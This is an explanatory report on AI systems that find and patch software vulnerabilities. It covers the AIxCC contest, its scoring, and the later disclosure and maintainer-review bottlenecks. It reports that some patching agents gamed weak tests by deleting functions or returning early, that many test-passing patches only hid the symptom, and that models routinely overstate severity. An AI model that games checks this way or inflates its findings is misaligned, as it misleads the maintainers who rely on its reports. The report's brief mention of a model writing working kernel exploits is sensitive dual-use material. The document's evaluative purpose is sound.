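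A fuzzer that has found an overflow will keep finding it, so the system has to remove duplicate crashes. Grouping crashes by stack trace (the list of functions that were running when the program crashed) is easy, but one flaw can produce several traces. *PatchIsland* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes how Atlantis, Team Atlanta's system, used its patches to find duplicates instead. When a new crash arrives, Atlantis reruns the input on the versions of the program it has already patched. If one of those patches stops the crash, Atlantis treats the crash as a duplicate. Atlantis also tests each new patch against the crashes still in the queue and those that older patches stop, and the new patch can replace an older one if it stops the same crashes. The method depends on the quality of the patches, because a patch that disables a whole message handler would stop every crash there, including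 those from an unrelated flaw.

To write the patch (here, the one-line check on length), an agent reads the sanitizer's report and searches the code for related functions. If the patched program fails to compile, or fails the proof or the project's own tests, the system includes the error message in the next attempt. These checks can take more than ten minutes for a large program, which limits how many attempts a system can make and how many agents it can run.

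Finally, the system links the proof, the patch and any matching alert from a static analyser into one report, which the contest called a bundle. The bundle saves a maintainer from having to work out which findings belong together.

### The final of August 2025

Seven of the 42 teams that entered reached the final. For about 143 hours, their systems worked without human help on 53 projects made from open-source software such as curl, Wireshark and systemd. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models, and none used up either budget. Five projects had no harness and were not scored. The other 48 contained 63 planted flaws, most written by hand so that language models could not recall them from their training data.

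DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven teams together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11. Zhang and colleagues count 25 real flaws and 12 patches. Their study came later and drew on the full database, so it may include flaws that nobody had confirmed when DARPA announced the results.

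DARPA first reported that the teams had found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). It later corrected the total to 63, which raised the rates to 86% and 68%. Some papers from 2026, such as the one by Xu and colleagues, still give the old rates. DARPA also wrongly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that the teams identified. It is a share of all planted flaws, and the teams patched 80% of those they identified.

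DARPA also reports an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, without specifying when the clock starts, and a cost of about $152 per task. That cost is too low for most purposes. Slides shown on stage at AIxCC define it as the cost per success, counting any correct proof, patch, bundle or alert assessment as a success. They put total spending at $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions after removing duplicates, and their accuracy rates imply that about 430 of these were correct. Duplicates probably account for most of the gap, because one team, Lacrosse, submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Without duplicates, the seven teams spent about $830 per correct submission. Dividing total spending by the number of patches alone gives about $3,600 per patch. These figures exclude development, for which each finalist had received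 $2 million.

### Points for proofs, patches and bundles

Under the scoring guide from AIxCC (2025), a proof was worth up to 2 points, a patch up to 6, and a correct judgement on a static analyser's alert up to 1. All three lost value with time, through the factor

$$\tau = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{time left}}{2 \times \text{total time}}$$

so a last-minute submission earned half. A bundle that correctly paired a proof with its patch added half of their combined value, plus 3 points if it also included the matching alert. Suppose a system proves the message flaw at once and patches it halfway through the time allowed. It gets 2 points for the proof, 4.5 for the patch and 3.25 for the bundle.

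An incorrect bundle lost points. Zhang and colleagues give the range as −7 to +7, but the guide sets the bonus for alerts to zero when a pairing is wrong, so the largest possible loss is 4. In the final, the loss was usually smaller. Seven of the eight incorrect bundles failed because the patch did not work. Such a patch had no value, so the bundle could lose at most 1 point, half the value of the proof.

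The total for each challenge was then multiplied by a factor for accuracy:

$$1 - (1-r)^4, \qquad r = \frac{\text{accurate submissions}}{\text{accurate} + \text{inaccurate submissions}}$$

The guide confirms this formula, and the penalties that Zhang and colleagues report match it. A team with 90% accuracy loses almost no points, while one with 50% loses 6% of its points and one with 40% loses 13%. Inaccurate submissions included proofs that did not reproduce a crash, patches that fixed nothing and patches that the same team later replaced. Repeated proofs of the same flaw did not affect accuracy. Neither did patches that compiled but failed the functional tests, because the organisers reasoned that developers also revise patches after a failed test.

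Because of the fourth power, a few wrong guesses barely lower a system's score. A system with one proof, one patch and one bundle in a challenge, all correct and early, has 12 points. If it then guesses wrongly at a patch for a second flaw, $r$ falls to 3/4 and it loses 0.05 points, while a correct early guess would add 6. Guessing would raise its expected score even at a success rate of 1%. After ten wrong guesses, though, $r$ is 3/13 and the system has lost 4.2 of its 12 points.

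Rival systems also affected each other's scores. To count as a fix, a patch had to stop every proof of that flaw that any team had submitted, along with the organisers' own. This improved the testing, because seven systems together find more ways to trigger a flaw than one. It also gave teams a reason to look for proofs that broke their rivals' patches. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* describes how the company's system, Buttercup, tested its proofs against existing patches and could submit proofs that might break those of other teams.

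### How Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck divided the work

The counts of correct proofs and patches in this table follow from the accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues publish.

| Team and system | Score | Correct proofs | Correct patches | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta, Atlantis | 392.8 | 43 of 43 | 31 of 37 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits, Buttercup | 219.4 | 28 of 31 | 19 of 24 | $39,600 |
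| Theori, RoboDuck | 210.7 | 34 of 55 | 20 of 63 | $31,800 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain, FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 28 of 35 | 14 of 60 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish, Artiphishell | 135.9 | 28 of 31 | 11 of 11 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug, BugBuster | 105.0 | 41 of 45 | 3 of 4 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse, Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | $7,800 |

Atlantis combines three bug-finding systems, one for C, one for Java and one for any language. Separate groups built them and deliberately used different methods. The C system inserts a lot of code into the program under test, which gives the fuzzer more information but can break the build. The any-language system inserts no code during the build and relies more on language models. These two systems share little, so that a crash in one does not bring down the other.

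Atlantis had eight patching agents: six that the team wrote, and the ready-made coding tools Aider and SWE-agent (Team Atlanta itself usually counts six). A coordinator hands each crash to workers that run in parallel, and each worker tries its agents one after another until a patch passes the checks. The first passing patch from any worker wins. The agents don't need to confer, and the system keeps working if a worker fails, but the rule favours fast agents. Kim and colleagues noticed that some agents quickly produced patches that merely deleted a function or returned early, which pass when a project has few tests. These patches would often have won if all the agents had started together, so Atlantis runs the agents most likely to be right first. Agents running at the same time also use models from different companies, so that one company's usage limit can't stall them all.

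Kim and colleagues give the patching result as 31 of 43. The 43 appears to be the number of flaws that Atlantis had proved. The seven teams together also patched 43 flaws, but the match is a coincidence.

Buttercup follows fixed workflows. Its designers broke the task into small, well-defined steps, reasoning that mid-priced models could handle them, and used language models only where older tools fall short. Fuzzers do most of the searching, with help from inputs written by language models. Four patching agents work in sequence. The first finds the root cause, the second chooses a strategy, the third writes the patch, and the fourth examines failures and suggests corrections. Trail of Bits (2025) calculated that Buttercup cost $181 per point, compared with $263 for Atlantis.

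RoboDuck gives language-model agents the most freedom. It is built around a database of suspected flaws. Agents filter them, try to prove them, patch them and match them to alerts. The patching agent decides its own next steps and can send questions about the code to a second agent. RoboDuck was also one of three systems that would patch a suspected flaw without a proof. Trail of Bits, drawing on an interview with the team, reports that it allowed up to two such patches for each one backed by a proof. Atlantis had the same ability, but its team switched it off to protect its accuracy.

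Theori spent the least per point of any team, $151, but its system, RoboDuck, lost second place to Buttercup because of its accuracy. Before penalties, RoboDuck had 227 points and Buttercup 220. The accuracy factor took 16.3 points from RoboDuck and 0.6 from Buttercup, and second prize was $1.5 million more than third. Most of RoboDuck's loss came from bursts of invalid patches in one or two challenges, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to strategy problems such as generating patches in parallel without removing duplicates properly. Patching without proofs does not seem to be the main reason, because two wrong guesses for each proved, patched and bundled flaw would remove only 2.6% of the points, and RoboDuck lost 7.2%. Its three correct patches without proofs also earned between 9 and 18 points. If Zhang and colleagues are right, better coordination among RoboDuck's own agents would have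 gained it more points than better patches.

### Which designs helped

Zhang and colleagues tested simple tools on the 63 planted flaws under laboratory conditions to see how much of the contest needed an elaborate system. Ordinary parallel fuzzing found 34. When given a proof of every flaw, a minimal agent that searches code and writes patches fixed 31 correctly, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, fixed 33. A system that did only this, but did it reliably for six days, would have finished in the top three.

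Language models made the most difference where fuzzing alone was weak. Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, partly because Java programs tend to expect more structured input. The contest systems found 22 of the 29 flaws that fuzzing missed. Many of these could be reached only by input with the right file format, compression or encoding, which random changes rarely produce but a language model can work out from the code. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges that supplied a recent code change. Two teams also used directed fuzzing, an older technique that steers the fuzzer towards chosen lines of code, but in those challenges it found no flaws that systems without it had missed.

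The systems that patched more accurately tended to test patches against several proofs, have a language model review failed attempts, or fuzz the program again after patching it. Artiphishell fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, and all 11 patches it submitted were correct. Eleven is a small sample, however, and a strict filter also rejects good patches. Nobody has tested the seven systems' components separately on one platform, so how much each component contributed is unknown.

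Xu and colleagues ran a small but more controlled comparison on 19 of the Java flaws. They built a fixed workflow, a single agent and a team of agents within one framework and compared them with Claude Code. Claude Code repaired 16 flaws, and the next best, a team of agents, repaired 13. Teams did not consistently beat a single well-designed agent, used far more computing, and were more likely to stray from the problem in complex cases. But the researchers counted a repair as correct if it stopped the proof from working and passed the functional tests, and many patches that do both are wrong.

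Two other results are more favourable to groups of agents. In their developers' own tests, Atlantis's ensemble repaired 84 of 92 contest flaws, and *Prism* (2026) reports 77 of 92 for a design with several teams of agents. That design also fixed 13 of 21 flaws whose location did not appear in the stack trace, at least 24 percentage points more than any system it was compared with. An ensemble's members make separate attempts and only one has to succeed, which is an advantage over a team working on a single patch.

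### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

In the laboratory test, the minimal agent produced patches that passed every automatic check for 57 of the 63 flaws. Two experts read these patches and rejected 26 of them (46%). They also rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38%). Judged by the automatic checks alone, the minimal agent would have appeared to fix 90% of the flaws, but it fixed 49%.

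The experts rejected patches for these reasons:

- Some suppressed the crash and left the cause in place. Faced with a loop that never ends, agents often added a fixed limit on the number of rounds.
- Some closed only one route to the flaw. A patch might correct one function that uses a faulty memory routine but leave the routine itself alone.
- Some changed what the program does. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures.
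- Some introduced a new flaw, such as a memory leak.
- Some showed a lack of specialist knowledge. In Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, agents relied on the length that a packet claims to have, although an attacker can set it to anything.

Atlantis and Buttercup did better in the contest, where judges rejected 16% and 21% of their patches. Zhang and colleagues compare these rates with the 38% and 46% above, but the two pairs measure different things. The contest rates cover all the patches a system submitted after its own filtering, possibly including some that failed for reasons such as a broken build. The laboratory rates cover only patches that had already passed the automatic checks. The systems also chose from different sets of flaws, since each could work only on those it had found or suspected.

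Seven Java flaws went unpatched by every contest system and both laboratory agents. Four of them were endless loops. A program stuck in a loop leaves no useful record of where it went wrong, and the patching agents depended heavily on such records.

A single patch sometimes fixes vulnerabilities that the system has not proved. The program shadowsocks contained five planted overflows, all from the same mistake repeated in one large function. Three systems patched some of these overflows without proving them, in some cases because an agent recognised the pattern and corrected every instance.

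### Failures of engineering

Stability explains most of the gap between first place and the rest. Atlantis kept scoring throughout the six days, while Buttercup and RoboDuck nearly stopped partway through. Wireshark was the likely cause. Its 47 harnesses took up about 21 GB each once compiled, or around 1 TB together, which can crash a system that doesn't manage its disks carefully. This explanation remains a hypothesis because the teams uploaded only part of their logs.

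Other faults were more ordinary. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. BugBuster earned the second-highest total for proofs, 70.1 points, but a bug in its submission software lost it most of its patch points, leaving only 14.2. Artiphishell's language-model budget was set incorrectly. Even Atlantis failed silently on every challenge from one Java project. These faults came to light only in the final, after three practice rounds.

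Systems also lost points when their procedures differed slightly from the organisers'. One flaw in systemd showed up only on the second run of the same input. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some systems ran it once, saw no crash and discarded a valid proof. In shadowsocks, some systems mistook the five overflows for a single one because their duplicate filters ignored line numbers. Atlantis allowed 30 minutes for each patch. In one Wireshark challenge, compiling the program took most of that time, so Atlantis failed to patch a flaw that one of its agents could patch in the laboratory.

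Team Atlanta also reports that Atlantis skipped files with "fuzz" in their path to avoid patching the test harness by mistake. A few hours before the deadline, the team noticed that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the names of the test projects, which would have made Atlantis skip everything. No project in the final had such a name.

### What newer models have changed

In February 2026, Team Atlanta repeated its patching test with newer models and reported the results in *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026). The team tested ten combinations of four general coding agents and five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, giving each combination the 63 planted flaws with their proofs. Team members read all 630 patches.

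| | Flaws correctly patched | Share of passing patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 33 of 63 | about 62% |
| Weakest combination, February 2026 | about 36 of 63 | about 60% |
| Best combination, February 2026 | about 45 of 63 | about 80% |

One general agent with no special instructions now patches about as many of the planted flaws as all seven contest systems did together. Its task is easier because it receives a proof for every flaw, while the contest systems had to find their own and manage dozens of projects at once. Each combination ran only once, so differences of a few patches mean little. Some details of the planted flaws were also public by October 2025, when daniel.haxx.se's *AIxCC curl details* (2025), by curl's maintainer, described those planted in curl. A model trained after that could have seen them.

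In Team Atlanta's test, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent software. Xu and colleagues concluded that architecture matters more than the model alone. The two findings are compatible because Team Atlanta compared four general coding agents that work in much the same way, while Xu and colleagues compared such an agent with fixed workflows and purpose-built patching systems.

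Even the best combination got about one in five of its passing patches wrong. Of 145 wrong patches, 55 changed how the program behaves and 38 treated the symptom rather than the cause.

Team Atlanta tested whether a language model could choose the best patch from those written by several agents. For each flaw, the model saw all the patches that had passed the tests but was not told which were correct. On flaws that at least one agent had got wrong, this selection nearly always did better than every individual agent. Three candidates were enough, and adding more did not reliably improve the result. In the 2025 contest, the team's Atlantis system had taken the first patch to pass, because a judging step would have added another possible point of failure.

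Zhang and colleagues cite Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, as a sign of rapid progress in finding and repairing flaws, and they expect stronger models to allow simpler systems. Coordination between agents may still matter. PentesterLab's weekly digest of security news (2026) reports that Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and let them search 15 open-source projects together. The agents chose their own specialities, shared tools and checked each other's findings. They found many flaws that separately assigned agents had missed, but the two groups' results overlapped little, so using both approaches would find more than either one.

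## From a discovered flaw to an installed fix

In the AI Cyber Challenge, a system's work on a flaw ended once it submitted a proof and a patch. Users of real software stay exposed until they install the repaired version, and several people have to act before they can. The steps for the overflow in the message handler would be as follows.

1. The finder, or a reviewer, reruns the 200-byte message on the current version and judges how much harm an attacker could do with it.
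2. If other finders have reported the same overflow, someone notices and merges the reports.
3. The finder tells the program's maintainers (the people who look after its code) in private and keeps the details from everyone else.
4. The maintainers decide whether the flaw matters, then accept a patch or write their own.
5. They release a new version, often with a public advisory.
6. Users install it, and so do the makers of other products that contain the program.

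By convention, finders who report a flaw privately publish it 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that happens within the 90 days (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). This gives users some time to update and means maintainers can't put off acting on a report indefinitely.

### Where the queue forms

Suppose agents report 100 flaws a week to a project whose maintainers can review 20. The backlog grows by 80 a week however fast the agents write patches, because maintainers have to review the patches too. If maintainers review reports in order, a report that arrives after four weeks has 320 ahead of it and waits 16 weeks, so its 90 days run out before anyone reads it.

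The next table adds two remedies to the same invented project. The first is a good patch attached to every report, which halves review time. The second is a filter that removes 30 duplicate reports and 20 false alarms each week.

| Remedy | Reports to review each week | Reviews each week | Growth of the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Patches attached | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Filter | 50 | 20 | 30 |
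| Both | 50 | 40 | 10 |

Real projects are often short of reviewers. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard on widely used open-source projects. In 94% of them, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year.

Anthropic, which uses Claude Mythos Preview and its other models to scan open-source software, has figures that show a similar imbalance. By 22 May 2026 it had reported 1,596 flaws, of which maintainers had patched 97, according to a post on a security mailing list at Openwall (2026). By 2 November, the totals were 5,087 and 629, according to the disclosure dashboard of Anthropic (2026). Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23.

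The reports went to 680 projects, which handle them separately, and some of the gap is ordinary delay. In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average almost certainly excludes flaws that were still unpatched, so the typical wait is probably longer. Some maintainers had asked the company to report more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

Another queue forms before maintainers hear of a flaw. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and the six outside security firms that Anthropic engaged had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic sent another 3,225 to maintainers without that review, some at the maintainers' request. More than 28,000 had been neither reviewed by the firms nor sent to maintainers.

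### The same flaw from several finders

When many organisations scan the same popular software, some of them find the same flaws. Akrites is a clearing house for vulnerability reports that the Linux Foundation launched in 2026 with technology companies. It warns that a popular library can receive one vulnerability "described five different ways from five reporters in one week" (quoted in another list message at Openwall, 2026).

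Maintainers may also have fixed the flaw already. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who works for the vulnerability data vendor VulnCheck, found 18 flaws in Anthropic's public ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. An earlier VulnCheck post mentions an OpenSSL flaw that another company, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. A single finder can also report the same flaw more than once. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) acknowledges that three of the company's totals fell in November because it had discovered that many of its reported findings repeated others.

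Secrecy makes duplicate findings harder to detect. For each unpublished finding, Anthropic's ledger lists a hash, a short code computed from the full report. The hash lets Anthropic prove later what it had written without revealing the flaw now. But two finders who describe the same flaw in different words get different hashes, so nobody can detect the overlap by comparing ledgers. Someone has to read both reports. A clearing house can do this, much as a CBRS database can add up interference that no single base station could measure, but its collection of unpatched flaws would be a valuable target for attackers.

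Merging the reports is easy once they are in one place. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that even simple AI tools do it well, especially when they compare the affected lines of code.

### False alarms and exaggerated severity

Deciding whether a reported flaw matters is harder, because that depends on what the program is supposed to withstand. A crash that only the machine's administrator can cause may be a bug but not a vulnerability. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* quotes one maintainer who writes that other AI-generated reports are typically right that a bug exists but "almost always wrong about the security model of our project".

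The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the Anthropic findings they reviewed, but that rate includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Garrity cites a much less favourable result from one maintainer, Daniel Stenberg of curl, though the sample is too small to give a rate. Of five findings from Mythos, Stenberg judged one to be a vulnerability, one an ordinary bug and three false alarms.

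The models also exaggerate severity. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. In Anthropic's own check in May, reviewers confirmed that 90.6% of the 1,752 flaws Mythos Preview had rated high or critical were real, but agreed with the rating for only 62.4%. Maintainers with time for 20 reports out of 100 could still protect their users fairly well if the severity labels showed which 20 were worst, but labels that mark 90 as urgent don't help them choose.

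Trail of Bits found that models rate everything as critical unless they are given explicit guidance, and that the best guidance comes from the project itself. It called a cryptography project's written security policy "dramatically effective" at reducing false alarms but gave no figure. Google's Chrome team also encourages developers to add files that describe which parts of the code trust which others, and a separate critic agent reads these files.

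### What the deployed programmes have fixed

Google's Big Sleep is an agent that searches for unknown flaws. The Record's *Google says 'Big Sleep' AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* reports that in 2025 it found one in the database engine SQLite. According to Google, attackers already knew about this flaw and were preparing to use it. Techzine's *Google's AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* reports that by August of that year Big Sleep had found twenty flaws in open-source software, including FFmpeg and ImageMagick.

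A second Google agent, CodeMender, writes patches. It contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Since July 2026, Google has attached CodeMender's patches to reports from OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects. Kilian and Ingram (2026) explain in *From Finding to Fixing* that these reports contain almost no false alarms because fuzzing has already triggered each flaw. The system tests each patch in isolation, and for now Google engineers read each one before it goes out. Projects can opt out, and Google sends no patches to those that restrict AI-written code.

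Google can fix flaws faster in its own browser. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that Chrome versions 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Language models now draft fixes for most Chrome vulnerabilities. By late July, Google had patched over 1,800 Chrome bugs in 2026, according to SecurityWeek.

Codex Security, one of two programmes OpenAI runs, scans customers' code and proposes patches. It began in 2025 under the name Aardvark, and between March and June 2026 it covered more than 30,000 codebases. People marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and software judged over 500,000 to be fixed. OpenAI does not explain how the software decides, or how many of those findings were real vulnerabilities, so the larger number is weak evidence of how many vulnerabilities were fixed.

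The other programme, Patch the Planet, pays security engineers, mainly from Trail of Bits, to work with open-source maintainers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says each engagement starts with a consultation, and that engineers reproduce every finding, remove duplicates and correct the severity before a maintainer sees it. In the first week, the engineers submitted 64 changes to 19 projects, which had merged 37 of them by the time Trail of Bits reported. A later running count covers 72 codebases and 2,055 issues, of which 1,376 had no patch yet. The projects had merged 472 of the 679 patches written, so most of the waiting here happens before the maintainers' review.

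After the AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers began telling maintainers about the real flaws the systems had found. ARPA-H, the US health research agency that co-funded the contest, reports in *AI Cyber Challenge showcases AI's Power to secure America's hospitals* that maintainers had discovered and patched one of these flaws in parallel. DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025) describes a further $1.4 million in prizes for teams that get their systems into use on critical infrastructure software, paid in steps of $10,000 up to $200,000 per team. All seven systems are open source. Neither agency says how many of the systems' 11 patches for real flaws maintainers accepted.

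| Programme | Found or reported | Confirmed | Patched | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source scans, to 2 November 2026 | 37,966 candidates, 5,087 reported | 6,009 of the 6,376 reviewed | 629 | Anthropic; outside firms did the confirming |
| Patch the Planet, running count | 2,055 | All, by the programme's engineers | 679 written, 472 merged | Trail of Bits |
| Codex Security, March to June 2026 | Not given | Not given | 70,000 according to people, 500,000 according to software | OpenAI |
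| Chrome 149 and 150 | Not given | Not given | 1,072 | Google |
| CodeMender, to October 2025 | Not given | Not given | 72 | Google DeepMind |
| Big Sleep, August 2025 | 20 | Not given | Not given | Google |
| Contest systems, real flaws | 18 | Not given | 11 written | DARPA and ARPA-H |

None of these figures measures installed fixes, and Anthropic warns that a released patch may not have reached many users. Almost every count also comes from the organisation that ran the programme, and the one detailed outside check found discrepancies. Garrity found 421 patched flaws listed on Anthropic's dashboard but only 202 in its ledger. Garrity also doubts the confirmation rate because the ledger listed more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones. That argument is weaker, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when an edit to its text changes its hash.

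Organisations seem to repair their own code much faster than volunteers can handle reports from outside. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Companies used another Anthropic model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which Anthropic says was possible largely because they were fixing their own code. But volunteers can be quick when they receive a few well-prepared reports. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged fixes for eight issues within hours of a private report from Trail of Bits.

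### Reviewing generated patches

Patches attached to reports save maintainers time only if they are usually right. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on six recent flaws whose repair needed changes in several places. Of 6,080 patches, 26% removed the flaw cleanly. Another 20.1% removed it but changed the program's behaviour in other ways, and 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both. The clean share was 31% when prompts contained only correct guidance and 15% when they contained deliberately wrong guidance.

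These results are far worse than those of Team Atlanta, whose best combination correctly patched about 71% of the contest flaws. Part of the difference arises because 1Password picked hard cases, while Team Atlanta's set was chosen for variety. A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, objects that 1Password's automatic grader was wrong about one time in three and that the study has no human baseline. To show why a baseline matters, the post cites the maintainers of the web server freenginx, who replaced a patch from Trail of Bits with one of their own that let any client crash the server.

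Trail of Bits, which works for OpenAI's programme, also says that the study misrepresents AI patching. In October 2026, 1Password added a note that its constraints may have limited the tools. The 26% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how patching agents perform in practice. The effect of wrong guidance is easier to believe, and it matters because an agent that starts from a mistaken report will probably write a worse patch.

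Maintainers also reject patches for reasons that tests do not measure. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects and would not have merged many that passed the automatic tests. The changes came from a general programming benchmark, so most were not security fixes. Maintainers' judgments are also not perfectly consistent, as the four accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged.

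Two patches that each fix a flaw can also create a new one when combined. Suppose a program never releases a block of memory, so an attacker can make the program run out of memory. One agent's patch releases the block in the function that uses it, and another agent's patch releases it in the calling function. Each patch passes every test. If a maintainer merges both, the program releases the same block twice, a flaw that attackers can often exploit. The patches change different files, so the merge software reports no conflict, and only tests on the combined version would catch the error.

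Chrome's system avoids some of these clashes by comparing alternative patches in one place. A fixing agent writes several candidate patches for a flaw, a critic agent picks the best, and the two agents revise it repeatedly before a developer reviews it. Google does not report how many faulty fixes get through. Separate companies that send patches to the same volunteer project have no shared critic, so the maintainer has to notice when two patches address the same problem.

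### Between the patch and the update

In open-source software, a fix can reveal the flaw. If a new line of code rejects messages longer than 64 bytes, anyone who reads it can see which function to attack and roughly what to send. Attackers can then target people who have not updated. Google uses the term "patch gap" for the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users' machines.

A change to Chrome typically takes weeks to reach the version that most people run, so Google adds serious security fixes directly to that version. It now plans weekly security updates and is testing two a week. If fixes are ready at random times, releasing twice a week instead of once cuts their average wait from 3.5 days to 1.75. A user who then doesn't restart the browser for another ten days remains exposed for all of that time.

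Google treats the restart as a large part of the problem. The company takes one or two days to triage and repair a flaw, then test and release the fix, and the wait for the user to restart can add substantially to the risk. On Apple computers, Chrome 150 restarts by itself when an update is waiting and no window is open. Google is also developing a way to replace parts of the running browser without a full restart. It has published no figures on how much either method shortens the delay.

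In other programs, a fix goes through more steps before it reaches users. Chrome depends on more than 2,300 outside components, about 1,700 of which reach users in some form. When the maintainers of one component fix a flaw, the developers of every product that contains it have to adopt the new version and then send an update to their own users. Google is moving Chrome's components to automatic updates, with checks because an update can itself be harmful.

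Many organisations also stay on old versions, and somebody has to adapt the fix to each version. Trail of Bits reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has cut this work from days to hours per fix. Akrites promises to act as maintainer for critical packages that no longer have one, but only for fixes to the latest version. It also plans to help operators of critical infrastructure install patches before attackers can exploit the flaws. If that means telling operators early, more people will know about a flaw while everyone else is still exposed.

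### Who should have the strongest tools

In April 2026, Project Glasswing began giving about 50 partners, mostly makers of essential software, access to Mythos Preview, a model that was not available to the public. In May, Anthropic argued that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model. It expected similar models to become widely available soon, and argued that early access would give the most important defenders an advantage before then.

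OpenAI's *Daybreak* argues that these capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few", because small organisations run vulnerable software too. OpenAI also restricts access, but to a wider group. Most approved defenders get GPT-5.5, while verified defenders get GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests, under closer monitoring. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months, and open-source maintainers, local governments and community banks can apply for it.

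The concern about attackers is realistic, because an intruder could use the same exploit that a defender needs to show that a flaw is serious. In a test on the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote 24 working exploits that give an ordinary user greater control of the machine.

A head start helps only if defenders install patches before attackers obtain a comparable model. Nearly seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers had patched 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported, so volunteer projects had yet to gain most of the benefit. Partners that repair their own products probably gained more, although Anthropic doesn't publish a total for their patches.

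Keeping a flaw secret also gives no protection against people who have already found it. Two days before the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that OpenAI had discovered. Entrants then withdrew five of the six registered attempts on Firefox, several of which had presumably relied on the same flaw. The SQLite case is similar, if Google is right about what the attackers knew.

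In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier rejects one premise of the restriction, that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. He also criticises Anthropic for withholding the details that would let others check. If he is right about Mythos, keeping it from the public denies attackers very little. But he gives no comparison, while Anthropic cites outside testers who ranked the model first on several tests. Anthropic also has a good reason to withhold some details, since most of the flaws have no patch yet.

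Wider access would help a small project whose maintainers use the tool before outsiders do, but it would also increase the number of outsiders who send reports. Some developers resent being left with the work. In August 2026, Yves-Alexis Perez (2026) replied on a security mailing list to a dispute about GNOME, a desktop system for Linux. One participant had written that projects that reject truthful security reports put their users at risk. Another, Eli Schwartz, answered that the companies behind the AI models were the ones putting users at risk.

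### Measured relief for maintainers

Automatic triage has the clearest numbers so far, and they come from the companies that built it. By March 2026, Chrome had already received more bug reports that year than in all of 2025. A person used to spend 5 to 30 minutes or more on each report. Google's system now filters out spam and duplicates, reruns the proof on the affected versions, estimates the severity and assigns an owner. Google estimates that this saves hundreds of developer hours a month. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported in March that Codex Security had cut false alarms by more than half during its trial, and redundant alerts by 84% in one case.

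Expert review before submission also seems to work, but it is expensive. Maintainers in Patch the Planet praise the accuracy of the reports, and at the time of the running count, projects had merged about 70% of the patches written. The maintainers' comments appear on a page that recruits further projects, so they are unlikely to be a fair sample. Nobody has compared similar projects with and without the programme. Each project gets an engineer for a week, which limits how far the approach can spread. Google and other donors have given $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund that supports maintainers directly.

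Big Sleep and CodeMender now check changes to Chrome every 24 hours, and in May 2026 they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities before release. Those flaws required no disclosure, and no user had to install a fix.

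## Teams of agents that defend a running network

Until users install a fix, someone has to find intruders on the network and remove them. The main public test of whether a team of learned agents can do this is CAGE Challenge 4, a contest that used a simulated network and closed in May 2024. According to Kiely and colleagues, the first two CAGE contests had one defender on a small office network, and the third had a team of defenders on a network of drones.

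Learned defenders did well in the easier settings. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that its winning single defender lost an average of 8.09 points over 100 steps against one scripted attacker. A defender loses 10 points for a single step with the main server compromised. *Learning Cyber Defence Tactics from Scratch with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extended the same simulator to teams, which learned to hold off three scripted patterns of attack.

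### What a defender sees and what its actions cost

At each step, a defender in CAGE 4 receives any new alerts from its own zones and chooses a command, unless it is still carrying out an earlier one. Monitoring happens automatically. Rice and colleagues list the other commands that act on a single machine as taking several steps.

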